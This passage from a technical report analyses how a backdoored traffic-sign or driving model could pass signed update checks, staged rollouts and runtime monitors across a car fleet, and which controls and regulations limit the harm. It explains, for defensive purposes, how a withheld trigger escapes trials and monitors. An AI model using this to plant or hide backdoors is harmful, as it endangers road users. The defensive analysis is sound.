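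| Poisoned model signed by an authorized supplier | Installs the poisoned model | Installs the poisoned model |

An attacker with stolen Director keys also needs access to the car's internal network, because the Primary always runs the full checks and would not pass on a forged image. An attacker who has already taken over another ECU could send the image directly to a weaker one.

Uptane's documents differ on what attackers can do with stolen image keys. The Uptane Standard requires the Director's description of an image to match the Image repository's, which should block a forged image that the Director hasn't selected. Uptane's deployment guide warns that attackers who compromise the Image repository could tamper with images undetected. The outcome probably depends largely on how the car maker fills the Director's database. If a script automatically adds every new image, the Director may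 select the forged one even if nobody has stolen the Director's keys. That would be much less likely if a person confirmed each new hash with the supplier.

The damage also depends on whose image keys the attacker has. An attacker with the recognizer supplier's keys can't sign brake software, because the car maker delegated only the recognizer's files to that supplier. An attacker with the car maker's own Targets keys could put every vehicle at risk. The Standard assumes that attackers never control both repositories at once, so Uptane doesn't guarantee protection if the keys to both are stolen.

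If keys are stolen, the car maker uses the offline Root keys to cancel them and issue new ones. ECUs with full checks can receive the new keys over the air. Uptane still recommends updating the affected cars by hand, usually at a dealership, because someone should inspect them and ECUs with partial checks can't securely replace keys over the air. Updating a million cars this way would be slow and expensive.

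### Why the signed poisoned model passes

Suppose the supplier unknowingly signs a version 4 that contains a backdoor. The signature is valid and the hash matches, both in the repositories and in the car. Uptane's other checks pass too, because the hardware type is correct, the release counter is higher than version 3's, and nothing has expired.

The test vehicles probably won't reveal the backdoor either, since they are unlikely to encounter the trigger. The camera unit then installs version 4 and reports success. The Uptane Standard excludes this kind of attack, "malware embedded in a trusted package", from the threats it covers.

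A car maker can require more than one party to sign an image. Uptane supports this through multi-role delegation. For example, the supplier's build team and the car maker's test team might both have to approve the same file, so one bribed engineer or stolen supplier key would not be enough to release a poisoned model. But both teams will still sign a poisoned model if they see only normal results.

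### Signed evidence of each production step

Uptane covers delivery, so the car maker needs another system to check how the supplier made the image. *Securing Automotive Software Supply Chains* (Moore, Yelgundhalli and Cappos, 2024) explains how in-toto, an open framework, does this. The project owner signs a layout that lists the production steps, the people or machines allowed to perform each one, and how files should pass between steps. Whoever performs a step signs an attestation, which records what went in and what came out. A verifier then compares all the attestations with the layout.

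A layout for the traffic-sign recognizer might look like this:

| Step | Who signs the record | What a verifier checks |
|---|---|---|
| Take in the encoder | Supplier's model registry | The registry signed it; there is no earlier record to compare |
| Fine-tune | Training server | Training started from the encoder in the registry |
| Scan for backdoors | Test team or outside laboratory | The scanned network came from fine-tuning |
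| Quantize and compile | Build server | The input is the scanned network |
| Package | Release team | The package contains the compiled network and the approved label table |

If an intruder swapped the network after the scan, its hash wouldn't match the next record, and if someone skipped the scan, a record would be missing. The same check would probably have caught the malicious LiteLLM versions, which had no records from the project's normal release steps. The link between scan and delivery may be the most useful part for a car maker.

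The records are weaker evidence of what happened within a step. An attacker who controls the build server can compile a tampered network and sign a record that looks correct. The supplier can guard against this by compiling on two separate servers and comparing the hashes. That doesn't work for fine-tuning, which isn't exactly repeatable, so an attacker on the training server could add a backdoor and sign the record as usual.

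### Who should check the evidence

Scudo is a proposal to deliver in-toto's records through Uptane. DeLong and Sirish (2023) report in *Uptane Community Endorses Scudo as Automotive Software Supply Chain Security Solution* that a simple majority of Uptane's active members accepted it. It remains an optional addition.

Its developers have changed their minds about where the checks should happen. *Scudo* (Moore, Sirish and Delong, 2022) proposed that cars check the full evidence themselves, with the Primary checking it for weaker ECUs. If no ECU could do this, the Image repository could check the evidence and send the car a signed summary. The paper accepted this only as a temporary solution, because an attacker who took over that repository could approve anything.

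In the 2024 version, Moore and colleagues move the full checks out of the car and divide them among three servers. One checks the evidence when an image enters the Image repository, another when the Director selects it, and the last when a gateway sends it to the car. Each server signs a summary, and the car requires all three signed summaries. An attacker who controls two servers still fails, because the uncompromised server will not sign.

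A test of this design with Toradex used a 187-mebibyte operating system image and one of the company's small computers. The metadata for a device grew from about 298 to 965 kibibytes, or 0.5% of the image's size. Each server took about 1.3 seconds to do the full check. The device checked the summaries in 0.21 seconds, compared with 37 seconds for the full evidence.

Moore and colleagues call the 37 seconds impractical. That is reasonable for a small ECU, but a parked car could wait that long for a new driving model, and the computer that runs the model would probably be faster. The evidence is also small, averaging about 0.2 mebibytes per image (41.4 mebibytes for 204 images). For models that affect how a car drives, the original plan looks practical, and the car would not have to trust any of the car maker's servers to have done the check.

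Either version checks only what the layout requires. If the supplier writes a layout that doesn't require a backdoor scan, every server can approve an image that nobody scanned. The car maker should therefore review the layout before accepting it and keep control of later changes to it.

### Poison that enters before the first record

In the example layout, the first record documents the supplier's registry receiving a particular encoder. If that encoder was already poisoned, all the later records will still be accurate and match one another. In practice, the records may begin even later if the supplier started keeping them only when it took over the research team's prototype.

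The supplier could ask the encoder's publisher for signed records of the original training. These would reveal whether someone changed the file between training and download, but not a backdoor that the publisher planted or that came from doctored training photographs. The records can show which photographs the publisher used, but someone still has to decide whether to trust those photographs.

The evidence becomes more useful once investigators suspect a backdoor. If the records are sound, investigators can rule out that a file was swapped during packaging and focus on the encoder, the photographs and the training server.

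### Checking the model every time the car starts

Uptane checks an image when the car installs it. Someone who later gets into the ECU, through a flaw in other software or with a repair tool, could replace the stored model without going through those checks.

Secure boot guards against such changes to the software that starts the ECU. The manufacturer stores a public key in a part of the chip that nobody can rewrite. At startup, the chip uses this key to verify the first program, which verifies the next one before running it, and so on up to the operating system. *Assuring Vehicle Update Integrity* (Kent, Cheng and Siegel, 2020) proposes a scheme of this kind for cars, in which ECUs verify their firmware at startup as well as during updates.

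The chain of checks may stop before it reaches the model. The model's weights are large and often sit with maps and other data in a separate storage area that the operating system reads only after startup. The ECU can then run a valid operating system and still load a tampered network.

The program that loads the model can close this gap by hashing the file each time it loads and comparing the result with a signed value. Hashing the recognizer's 86 megabytes would take less than 0.2 seconds on a computer that hashes 500 megabytes per second. A driving model with 2 billion 8-bit weights would take about 4 seconds, which might be too long for a driver who wants to leave at once. Linux's dm-verity feature spreads out the work by checking each block of storage as the computer reads it.

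The program should verify the signature of the model copy it has already read into memory, because an attacker might otherwise swap the file between the check and the loading. It should also check the version, since an old poisoned model still has a valid signature. The signature should cover the label table and settings as well as the weights.

The report that an ECU sends after an update cannot replace this check. It includes the hash of the installed image, but Uptane defines that hash as the one in the signed metadata, so an ECU can apparently copy it without reading the file again. The Director might then keep listing a clean version 5 for a car whose network someone has replaced.

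### When the model travels as data

Engineers may think of a new set of weights as data, like a map, and send it separately from the software. This doesn't have to weaken the protection, because Uptane allows data-only images, which can go through both repositories like any other image.

The protection is weaker for files that the Director creates for individual cars. The Image repository can't approve these in advance with its offline keys, so the car relies on the Director's signature alone. If a car maker sent each car a label table for its country this way, someone with stolen Director keys could swap the labels, even on an ECU that makes the full checks. For ECUs that matter to security, Uptane recommends keeping such files in the Image repository, although this makes them harder to change quickly.

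Delta updates, which contain only the differences from the installed version, can have the same weakness if the Director computes them on demand. They also save little data for a retrained network, because nearly every weight has changed. Sending the complete model through both repositories is simpler and safer. If the car maker uses deltas, the ECU should rebuild the whole file and compare its hash with the Image repository's value before using it.

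The greatest risk comes from software that downloads its own models. A supplier might let the recognizer fetch new weights directly from the supplier's cloud server to avoid waiting for the car maker's next release. Uptane never checks those files, however well the car maker runs its repositories. If the loading program accepts only models on a list signed by the car maker, it will reject the downloaded weights, and the supplier will have to send new ones through the normal update process.

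## How far could a bad model spread, and what limits the harm in the fleet?

A bad model can reach every car that accepts the update, and ordinary faulty updates have reached thousands of cars within a day or two. Car makers usually stopped those updates quickly because drivers noticed the faults. A backdoor may go unnoticed in those first days, so a staged release gives little protection against it. The harm depends on how quickly the car maker can find and repair the affected cars, and on whether other systems in the car can overrule the model.

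### Which computers an update can reach

In 2025, US recalls that car makers repaired at least partly over the air covered 4.4 million vehicles, about 15% of the 29.3 million in all vehicle recalls, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026). (A car in two recalls counts twice.) Tesla accounted for 5.1 million of the 6.8 million vehicles in over-the-air recalls in 2024, but for only 0.7 million in 2025, when Ford had 2.4 million. Over-the-air repair is therefore no longer mainly a Tesla practice, although a few large recalls can change these totals a lot.

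The counts don't show which computers in a car can receive updates. According to Business Motoring, the eSync Alliance claims that most car makers designed their OTA systems around the infotainment screen and the telematics unit. It argues that many controllers for brakes, steering and driver assistance get new software only at a workshop or not at all. The alliance has an interest in making this gap look large because it promotes OTA technology and advertises that more than 5 million vehicles use systems built to its specification.

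Recent recalls support part of the claim. Toyota dealers have to update the motor-generator controller in 30,978 plug-in hybrids from the 2026 model year, according to Boston 25 News' *Recall alert* (2026). WSOC-TV's *Recall alert* (2026) describes a similar dealer update to the rearview camera software in more than 356,600 Audis.

But some car makers can already reach safety systems remotely. *Проблем с въздушните възглавници на Tesla Model 3*, in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, reports that Tesla is changing how the side airbags deploy in more than 131,000 Model 3 cars by OTA update. Ford can update the anti-lock brakes of its Mustang Mach-E the same way. NHTSA (2025) announced a recall of eight of these cars because such an update could remove power brake assist, and Transport Canada explains that the cars may have received the wrong software. A car maker can't assume that a controller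 is out of reach just because it matters for safety, so it needs a list of the controllers that OTA updates can reach in each car model.

The computer that runs a large driving model is probably among the easiest to reach with an update. In *China speed and the challenge for Western OEMs* (Beecham, 2026), Mike Gardner, director of the eSync Alliance, explains that many older designs have no common update system across their separate ECUs. Newer designs with a central computer make updates simpler, and a car maker would also run a large neural network on that computer.

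Owners also slow the spread. Consumer Reports' *OTA Car Software Updates* notes that many cars ask the driver before installing an update, that some updates take 90 minutes, and that Hyundai and Kia require an active subscription. This slows the rollout of both a poisoned model and the update that replaces it.

### How fast faulty updates have spread

On October 10, 2025, Jeep released an infotainment update for its 4xe plug-in hybrids. Some Wrangler owners who installed it lost power while driving. Jeep canceled the update and, the next evening, began restoring the previous version over the air, according to Bell's *Jeep Software Update Causes Major Powertrain Glitches in Wrangler 4xe SUVs* (2025). Owners had to accept the faulty update on the screen, but the repair installed automatically.

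The manufacturer's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025), lists 24,238 affected cars. NHTSA had received more than 200 complaints by October 14, though the manufacturer knew of no crashes or injuries. The temporary repair took about a day, but in February 2026 NHTSA still listed the recall as lacking a final remedy.

Rivian reacted faster in November 2023, when a faulty update could make the defroster controls unavailable. It canceled the update within two hours, after 1,463 vehicles had installed it, and had repaired all of them within six days of the release, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-783* (2024). 404 Media quotes the company as saying that the affected vehicles were 3% of its fleet. In a fleet of a million cars, the same share would mean 30,000 cars affected within two hours.

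A Tesla update from October 2021 is the closest precedent for a faulty driving model. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) explains that the update disrupted communication between two chips, which made the neural networks that process video run less consistently. The networks sometimes miscalculated the speeds of other vehicles, causing the car to brake for no reason. Tesla had released the update late Saturday to a limited group of early users. It received complaints the next morning, began installing a corrected version on Monday, and by Friday had repaired all but 17 of the 11,704 cars.

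A Volvo fault from 2025 is more like a backdoor, because it appeared only under unusual conditions. The brakes could fail after the car had coasted downhill for at least a minute and a half in certain driving modes, according to Jalopnik's *Volvo Recalls 14,000 EVs And PHEVs From 2020-2026*. Volvo released the software on April 25 and filed the recall on June 12, as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V392* (2025) records. That is 48 days, compared with a few days in the other cases, and at least one driver had crashed by then. (Jalopnik reports that only dealers could install the faulty version, while Consumer Reports calls it an OTA update.)

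### What a staged release catches

Suppose the car maker sends version 4 of the traffic-sign recognizer to 1% of its million cars and waits a week. Those 10,000 cars provide 70,000 car-days of driving. A random fault that occurs once per 10,000 car-days should appear about seven times. If the events are independent, the chance that it never appears is e⁻⁷, or about 0.1%, so the car maker will almost certainly learn of the fault if drivers or cars report it. If only one event in ten leads to a report, the chance of receiving no reports is about 50%.

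A backdoor causes no events if the attacker withholds the trigger, no matter how many cars are in the trial or how long it lasts. The table uses the earlier assumptions that each car passes 50 signs a day, the recognizer misreads about 2% of ordinary signs, and the backdoor works on 94% of signs that carry the trigger.

| Problem in version 4 | Expected during the trial week | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
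| Random fault, once per 10,000 car-days | 7 events | The car maker notices |
| Random fault, once per million car-days | 0.07 events | The trial misses a fault that will occur about once a day in the full fleet |
| Backdoor triggered by rain | Thousands of misread signs | The car maker notices if it rains where the trial cars drive |
| Backdoor triggered by a mark on one sign in a million | About 3 misread signs | They are lost among about 70,000 ordinary errors |
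| Backdoor with a withheld trigger | None | The trial misses it |

Even for random faults, a week without incidents is limited evidence. If no event occurs in 70,000 car-days, the car maker can be 95% confident only that the fault is rarer than about once per 23,000 car-days (70,000 / 3). A fault just below that rate would still occur about 43 times a day in the full fleet.

The choice of trial cars matters as much as their number. A trial in a flat region would probably have missed the Volvo fault. The car maker should therefore pick cars from different climates and landscapes, and run longer trials for functions that depend on rare conditions. When the update also closes a security hole, a longer trial leaves most of the fleet vulnerable for longer.

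A staged rollout still helps against a backdoor if someone discovers it by other means during the trial, since only 10,000 cars would need repair. But an attacker who follows the release can wait to trigger it until the whole fleet has the update.

### Stopping the update and switching off the function

Once the car maker suspects a model is bad, it can stop the release immediately. Tesla and Rivian both did this, which protected cars that hadn't yet installed the faulty version but not the rest.

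The car maker can also switch off the function that uses the model. In 2021, Tesla disabled collision warnings and automatic emergency braking on affected cars until they had the corrected software. For the traffic-sign recognizer, the car maker could set cruise control to ignore the recognizer's output, and drivers would lose little. Switching off a model that plans the car's path removes the whole driving function, which for a robotaxi company could mean parking the fleet.

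Engineers have to build this switch before they need it. Cars must accept the command only with a valid signature, or an attacker could use the switch to turn off emergency braking in every car.

### Going back to an earlier model

The release counter blocks old versions, so the car maker can't reinstall version 3 as it is. Rather than turn the counter off, the car maker can package version 3's network as a new release, version 5, and sign it again. The counter then rises as usual.

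The old package may also bring back old security flaws. Jeep avoided this problem in 2025 because, according to The Drive, the update it reversed hadn't fixed anything critical. But suppose version 4 of the recognizer also repaired a memory error in the program that reads camera frames. Reinstalling all of version 3 would remove the backdoor but also bring back the memory error.

A supplier can prepare for this by making the network replaceable separately from the surrounding code. Version 5 could then combine version 3's weights and label table with version 4's repaired program. The supplier still has to test that combination before release, since nobody has run it in a car.

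Not every car will get the replacement quickly. About 1,000 of the 11,469 recalled Volvos still lacked the OTA repair on July 15, 2025, a month after the recall, according to NHTSA. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V392* (2026) shows that 82 remained unrepaired at the end of April 2026. At the same rates, a fleet of a million would have about 87,000 unrepaired cars after a month and 7,000 after ten months.

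Recalls in general reach fewer cars. NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026) found that, on average, 65.8% of vehicles were repaired in recalls that began between 2012 and 2022. That average covers every kind of repair and includes many older cars; the rate for cars up to three years old is about 87%. Even at the higher rate, about 130,000 of a million cars would keep the poisoned model, so a car maker that can update the recognizer only at a workshop has a strong reason to test it longer before release.

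### When the earlier model has the same base

If the backdoor came from the downloaded encoder, version 3 may contain it too. Rolling back to version 3 would then leave the cars exposed while the car maker told drivers that it had fixed the problem. The rollback could also make things worse, because training after version 3 may have weakened the backdoor.

Before rolling back, the car maker should therefore find out what the two versions have in common. The older version is a good replacement if the attacker changed the weights or the label table only while the supplier was preparing version 4. If both versions were built from the suspect encoder, the supplier needs a model built without it, which may take months to train and test.

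A carmaker could keep a backup model ready, perhaps a smaller and less accurate recognizer trained from another encoder. It would then have to pay for a second model that its cars may never use. For a speed-limit display, switching the function off is cheaper. A company whose business depends on automated driving may find the backup worth the money.

### Finding the affected cars

Car makers that keep good installation records can quickly find the cars that installed a particular update. In the Jeep case, the manufacturer opened its safety investigation on October 14, met the same day to determine the affected cars, and filed the recall three days later. It identified the cars from its OTA records. Tesla used firmware records, Rivian used data on completed installations, and Volvo looked for cars that had downloaded the faulty brake software, as NHTSA notes in an amended recall report.

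Installation records can have gaps, especially for workshop repairs. According to Ford's *Chronology of Defect / Noncompliance Determination*, in late 2024 the company began auditing software that dealers had installed during earlier repairs. For the first three repair campaigns it checked, Ford didn't have enough data to confirm that the cars had received the right software.

A poisoned encoder creates a harder search, because its name doesn't appear in a list of installed updates. The car maker needs a lineage record, which links each model to the models and data that went into it. Suppose a warning names encoder A, and the supplier has used it like this:

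| Recognizer | Connection to encoder A | What the record must contain to reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Version 3 | Fine-tuned from A | The base model |
| Version 4 | New student network, distilled from version 3 | The teacher |
| Version 5 | Trained from encoder B on photographs that version 4 labeled | The model that labeled the photographs |

A record of base models alone would identify only version 3. The car maker might then declare version 4 safe, or replace it with version 5 without knowing that version 5's labels came from a suspect model. Not every connection passes on a backdoor, but the supplier needs the full list to decide which versions to test first.

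Without a complete record of where the encoder is used, the car maker would have to either switch off every camera function that might contain it or leave them all on while waiting for its suppliers to answer. Investigators may also want this record, because a shared encoder is an obvious thing to check if several unrelated products begin to make similar mistakes.

### Catching a plainly unsafe maneuver

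The car can check a planned path against simple rules before following it. One rule is that it must be able to stop before the nearest obstacle. If v is the car's speed, t the delay before it brakes and b its deceleration, the stopping distance is

d = v × t + v² / (2b)

At 50 km/h, with a half-second delay and a deceleration of 6 m/s², the car needs about 23 meters to stop. If a backdoored model planned to keep driving toward a cyclist stopped in the lane, the check would reject the plan and brake when the cyclist was about 23 meters away. The check needs no information about the backdoor or its trigger. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposes a fuller set of such rules, which also covers moving traffic and lane changes.

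The rule depends on accurate information about the road. In the BadDreamer experiment, the poisoned world model left the rider out of its prediction, and the planning network then planned to keep going. A rule that took its obstacles from the same prediction would also miss the rider and approve the plan. The check needs a separate source, such as radar or a second network that shares no encoder, teacher or training labels with the first.

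The Tesla case shows how a fault in a network can spread to a safety check. Automatic emergency braking is supposed to act when the driver or another system makes a mistake, but in this case it relied on the disturbed video networks.

Another kind of monitor flags camera images unlike those in the training data. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Weiss and colleagues, 2020) tested one, called SelfOracle, in a driving simulator. It predicted 77% of the failures, up to six seconds in advance. Unfamiliar conditions such as bad weather caused those failures, so the figure doesn't measure how often SelfOracle would catch a backdoor. It would probably catch backdoors less often, because a small sticker changes very little of the image, and the rider in BadDreamer looked like an ordinary road user.

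Monitors also trigger by mistake. If a monitor brakes wrongly once per 10,000 car-days, a fleet of a million cars will brake without reason about 100 times a day, sometimes with another vehicle close behind. Engineers therefore set the limits so that the monitor intervenes only when danger is fairly clear. A backdoor that makes the car swerve toward oncoming traffic would cross those limits, but one that makes it follow other cars slightly too closely might not.

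### Catching a plausible but wrong speed limit

The stopping-distance rule doesn't help much when the recognizer reads a 30 km/h sign as 80. On an empty road, a car traveling at 80 km/h can stop before the nearest visible obstacle, so the rule allows that speed. If someone then steps into the road 30 meters ahead, a car at 30 km/h stops within 10 meters, assuming the same delay and deceleration as before. A car at 80 km/h needs 52 meters and would hit the person at about 59 km/h, even if its emergency brakes worked perfectly.

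The car needs evidence of the speed limit besides the camera's reading. A map may show that the road is residential, with a limit of 30. But maps can be out of date, and temporary signs at roadworks are one of the main reasons to read signs with a camera. A simple rule is to accept a lower limit from either the map or the camera, and a higher one only when both agree. That would stop the car from speeding up to 80 if a poisoned model misread the sign.

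The same rule makes the opposite attack easier. If a backdoor makes the model read a 120 sign as 30 on a motorway, the car would accept the lower value and slow down in fast traffic, risking a rear-end collision. The car maker could limit how sharply cruise control slows for a sign, and have the car ask the driver to confirm any large change that the map doesn't support.

A second recognizer could also provide a reading to compare with the first. Suppose the backdoor works on 94% of marked signs, and an independent, clean network makes the same error on 0.5% of them. Both would then give the same wrong limit on only about 0.5% of marked signs (0.94 × 0.005). If the second network started from the same poisoned encoder, both might give that wrong limit on nearly every marked sign.

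Even two unpoisoned recognizers will often disagree. If each is right on 98% of ordinary signs and their errors are independent, they give different answers on up to 4% of signs, or about two a day for each car. Warning the driver every time would be annoying, and drivers might soon switch the feature off. The car can instead keep the previous speed limit and record the disagreement.

Those records may be more useful when the car maker compares them across the fleet. Suppose 1,000 of its cars pass a 30 km/h sign bearing the attacker's mark each day. About 940 would read it as 80, while the map and a clean second recognizer both gave 30. Ordinary errors would rarely produce the same wrong reading so often at one sign, so this sign would stand out even if no single reading looked alarming. The method requires cars to send data to the car maker, which raises privacy questions, and it works only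 after the attacker starts using the trigger. It would also miss a mark that the attacker shows to one car and then removes.

### Separating the model from the rest of the car

Car makers separate infotainment from driving functions so that a fault or an intruder in one can't easily affect the other. A gateway between them can block all but approved messages. In the Jeep case, this separation was incomplete, so faulty software in the telematics unit could make the hybrid controller reset and leave the car without power.

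Central computers make separation harder, because programs that used to run on different ECUs now share one machine. Sghaier and colleagues warn that an attacker could start with a less protected function such as infotainment and work toward a safety function such as collision avoidance. The car maker can run the programs in separate virtual machines, but a serious flaw in the software that separates them could still let an attacker through.

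The operating system can also restrict what the model's process can do. The traffic-sign recognizer needs to read camera frames and its own files, and to return a sign number with a confidence score. It doesn't need internet access, permission to change other files, or direct access to the brakes. If the system denies it those rights, an attacker who exploits a memory error in the program that runs the network can do much less damage. The system should also limit the process's memory and computing time, so that a faulty model can't slow down more important programs.

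These restrictions would work well against malicious code, and against a recognizer that tried to send a brake command. They wouldn't stop a wrong speed limit, because "80 km/h" is an approved message in the correct format. The car maker can limit that harm by reducing what the message controls. It could show the recognized limit only on the dashboard for the first few months, record how often it differs from the map and from what drivers do, and connect it to cruise control later. An attacker could wait out those months too, but the car maker would have a record of normal behavior to compare with once the model starts to affect the car's speed.

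## Which of these controls do vehicle rules require?

European and Chinese rules require car makers to protect updates against tampering and to manage risks from suppliers. None of the main rules in Europe, China or the United States explicitly requires a car maker to test a model's weights for backdoors or to release an update in stages. Whether anyone considers the risk of a poisoned encoder therefore depends largely on how well the car maker assesses its own risks. The United States instead bans some software because of who controls the company that made it.

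### UN Regulation 155 and risks from suppliers

UN Regulation 155 sets cybersecurity requirements for type approval, in which an authority examines a vehicle design before the car maker may sell cars built to it. The European Union made the regulation compulsory for new designs in July 2022 and for all new cars in July 2024. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) includes amendments up to January 10, 2025.

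A car maker first needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its cybersecurity management system. For each vehicle type, it must carry out an "exhaustive risk assessment", manage supplier-related risks, put protections in place and test that they work. The approval authority checks the documents and tests some of the protections on a vehicle, concentrating on the risks rated high. It must refuse approval if it doesn't get enough information.

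An annex to the regulation lists threats that every risk assessment has to consider. They include software manipulated before the update process, even if the process itself is intact, and software "engineered to enable an attack". A poisoned sign recognizer fits both descriptions, although the regulation never mentions AI models or training data.

The countermeasures in the annex are less useful. The annex lists secure update procedures against software manipulated before an update, but these would deliver a poisoned model intact. The only countermeasure it lists against software built to enable an attack is good cybersecurity practice in development. But if a listed countermeasure isn't sufficient, the car maker has to find another that is. An authority could use this requirement to ask what the car maker has done about the encoder.

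In the traffic-sign case, one assessor might ask for the encoder's name, the supplier's training records and the results of a backdoor scan, while another might accept a statement that the supplier signs its files and follows a recognized standard. The regulation requires assessors to have cybersecurity skills and knowledge of automotive risk assessment, but not of machine learning.

The encoder's publishers don't have to answer to the vehicle approval authority. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, guidance from the UK's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, says that only vehicle manufacturers can obtain approval under Regulation 155. Manufacturers have to pass security requirements on to their suppliers, and the UN's interpretation document gives contracts as one way to do this. But a university group that put a free encoder online has no contract with anyone in the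 supply chain.

Under the regulation, car makers or their suppliers must give the authority enough information to do its checks, and the authority must keep that information confidential. A supplier that won't tell a car maker which encoder it used, because it considers that a trade secret, could still tell the authority.

### UN Regulation 156 and the update itself

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), which covers software updates, entered into force on January 22, 2021. It requires both an update management system and certain features in the vehicle. Slides by the Italian company Intecs Solutions (2021) summarize the vehicle requirements: the car maker must ensure the integrity and authenticity of updates, and a car must restore its functions if an over-the-air update fails.

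This is the closest the UN rules come to requiring a signature. They leave the method open, but a car maker would normally use digital signatures, as Uptane does. The requirement to recover from a failed update wouldn't help against a poisoned recognizer, because the update carrying it would install successfully.

The regulation also introduced a software identification number, RXSWIN, that inspectors can read from the car. It identifies the software relevant to a particular approval, such as the one for steering. It doesn't show what a neural network was trained from, so two recognizers built from different encoders could both have valid numbers.

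Regulation 156 doesn't require a staged release. If version 4 of the recognizer passes the car maker's checks, the car maker can send it to all one million cars on the first day.

### Standards that fill in the details

Regulation 155 specifies what car makers must achieve but leaves most of the methods open. Car makers commonly use ISO/SAE 21434, a 2021 cybersecurity engineering standard, to meet it. The regulation mentions that standard only in a footnote, as an example of what assessors should know. ISO 24089, from 2023, is a similar standard for software updates.

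ISO/SAE 21434 covers how a car maker and a supplier divide security work, and how to assess components not developed specially for the vehicle. A downloaded encoder is such a component, so a supplier that follows the standard carefully should check where it came from. ISO 24089 covers planning and running update campaigns, and a car maker can plan a staged release as part of that work.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is the standard most relevant to the recognizer. It covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, including the choice of training and test data, the evidence that a model is safe enough, and monitoring after release. It mainly addresses unsafe errors rather than sabotage, so a supplier could follow it well and still have a backdoor in its model. The data records kept under the standard would help investigators later, though.

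All three standards are voluntary unless a contract or a law refers to them.

### What changed in 2026

A UN working group has begun to consider approvals for individual parts. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulations, describes a subgroup set up by May to develop approval of components and separate technical units. The group hadn't settled how far this should apply to Regulations 155 and 156. If it does, the maker of a camera unit might have to show its own security evidence to an authority, which could let the assessor examine the encoder more directly.

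A new version of Regulation 156, the 01 series, extends the use of software identification numbers. An interpretation document on GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* page says that before updating registered vehicles, the car maker needs a number for every approval it assesses during the update process, except for systems it doesn't plan to update. Germany proposed amendments to Regulations 155 and 156 in March, and the UK commented on them in April, according to the document list in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 156*.

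Rules on automated driving mostly rely on these two regulations for security. Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires car makers to demonstrate protection against attacks by complying with Regulation 155. The UN forum also planned to adopt a broader regulation on automated driving systems in 2026. Drafts of that regulation required a safety case (a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is safe) and an audit of the car maker's safety management. An assessor could ask about a poisoned model in that audit, but the approach again depends on the car maker identifying the risk.

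### China's standards and update approvals

China has two mandatory national standards that resemble the UN regulations. GB 44495 covers vehicle cybersecurity and GB 44496 covers software updates. The government issued both in August 2024. They have applied to new vehicle types since January 1, 2026, and will apply to types approved earlier from January 1, 2028.

Like Regulation 155, GB 44495 requires a management system that covers suppliers, but it is more specific about technical protections and how to test them. For example, it explicitly requires a car to check that a downloaded update is authentic and intact. Like the UN version, this requirement doesn't stop a model that was poisoned before the update was signed.

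China also requires car makers to file OTA updates with the authorities before release, under a notice from February 2025. Under a policy from 2021, they need approval to add or update automated driving functions. Officials can therefore ask about a new driving model before its release, which they might not be able to do elsewhere. But they would need to know what to ask, and a filing that describes better sign recognition wouldn't reveal a backdoor.

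Kong (2026) reports in *China to make car connectivity mandatory as US moves to tighten ban* that a further standard will require new vehicles with driver assistance to support continuous safety monitoring, data recording and remote management. The recordings could help investigators find a road sign that many cars misread. Remote management also gives attackers another channel to target, so securing it is as important as collecting the data.

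### Why the EU AI Act hardly applies

Article 15 of the EU AI Act of 2024 is the legal text that best describes this problem. It requires developers of high-risk AI systems to take measures, where appropriate, against manipulated training data and manipulated pre-trained components, a category that includes the encoder.

For vehicles under EU type approval, however, most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply directly. The European Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules on AI safety components. Until it does, the supplier of the traffic-sign recognizer has no duty under Article 15, and car makers have to deal with poisoned models under Regulation 155's general wording. The EU chose this approach because vehicles already had their own approval system and overlapping checks would have been expensive.

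### The US rule on connected vehicles

The United States has no type approval. Car makers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the government's cybersecurity advice for them is voluntary. The connected-vehicle rule, which took effect on March 17, 2025, is a national security measure that bans certain software and hardware linked to China or Russia, starting with model year 2027 for software and model year 2030 for hardware.

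The rule covers software for communicating with the outside world and for automated driving. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025) explains that "automated driving" begins at Level 3, where the car can do the whole driving task under at least some conditions. A recognizer that shows speed limits or adjusts cruise control is driver assistance, so the ban on automated-driving software wouldn't cover it. Press reports, including Jacobs's *US bans Chinese software from connected cars, triggering a major industry overhaul*, have sometimes claimed otherwise.

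Suppose instead that the recognizer is part of a Level 3 system. Federal rules in eCFR's *ICTS Supply Chain* (2025) bar the car maker from knowingly selling the car if a company under Chinese or Russian control designed, developed, made or supplied the software. If there is any foreign interest in the software, the car maker must also certify that it checked the supply chain. Its records must at least identify the author, component name and supplier of every proprietary addition.

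Under the Bureau's ban, one Chinese subcomponent makes the whole automated-driving suite count as Chinese. Some commenters asked for a minimum threshold, but the Bureau refused because companies could add harmless code until the banned share fell below it.

None of this requires anyone to examine what the software does. A new model sent over the air doesn't by itself require a new certification, unless the car maker discovers it gave misleading information about the software's source.

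### How the US rule treats open models

The rule applies to "software-based components" and doesn't mention model weights, so lawyers could argue over whether weights are software or data that software reads. A company that needs an answer for a particular transaction can ask the Bureau for an advisory opinion.

Open-source software is exempt, but an open model probably doesn't qualify. The exemption covers software whose human-readable source code is available "in its entirety". The Bureau added those words partly because of how AI developers had come to use the term "open-source". Weights aren't readable source code, and publishers often keep the training data and programs private. Even if the original encoder qualified, a supplier that fine-tuned it for a product and didn't share the result would lose the exemption.

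The rule also exempts software components that existed before March 17, 2026, as long as no company controlled by a foreign adversary has maintained or changed them since. The table applies these provisions to an encoder in a Level 3 system.

| Encoder | Likely treatment under the US rule |
|---|---|
| Published by a Chinese company in June 2026 and fine-tuned privately | Banned if weights count as software |
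| Published by the same company in 2025 and not changed by it since | Allowed as older software |
| Published by a US company that employs Chinese citizens | Allowed, because employees' citizenship alone doesn't count |
| Published by a US university after an intruder poisoned it | Allowed |

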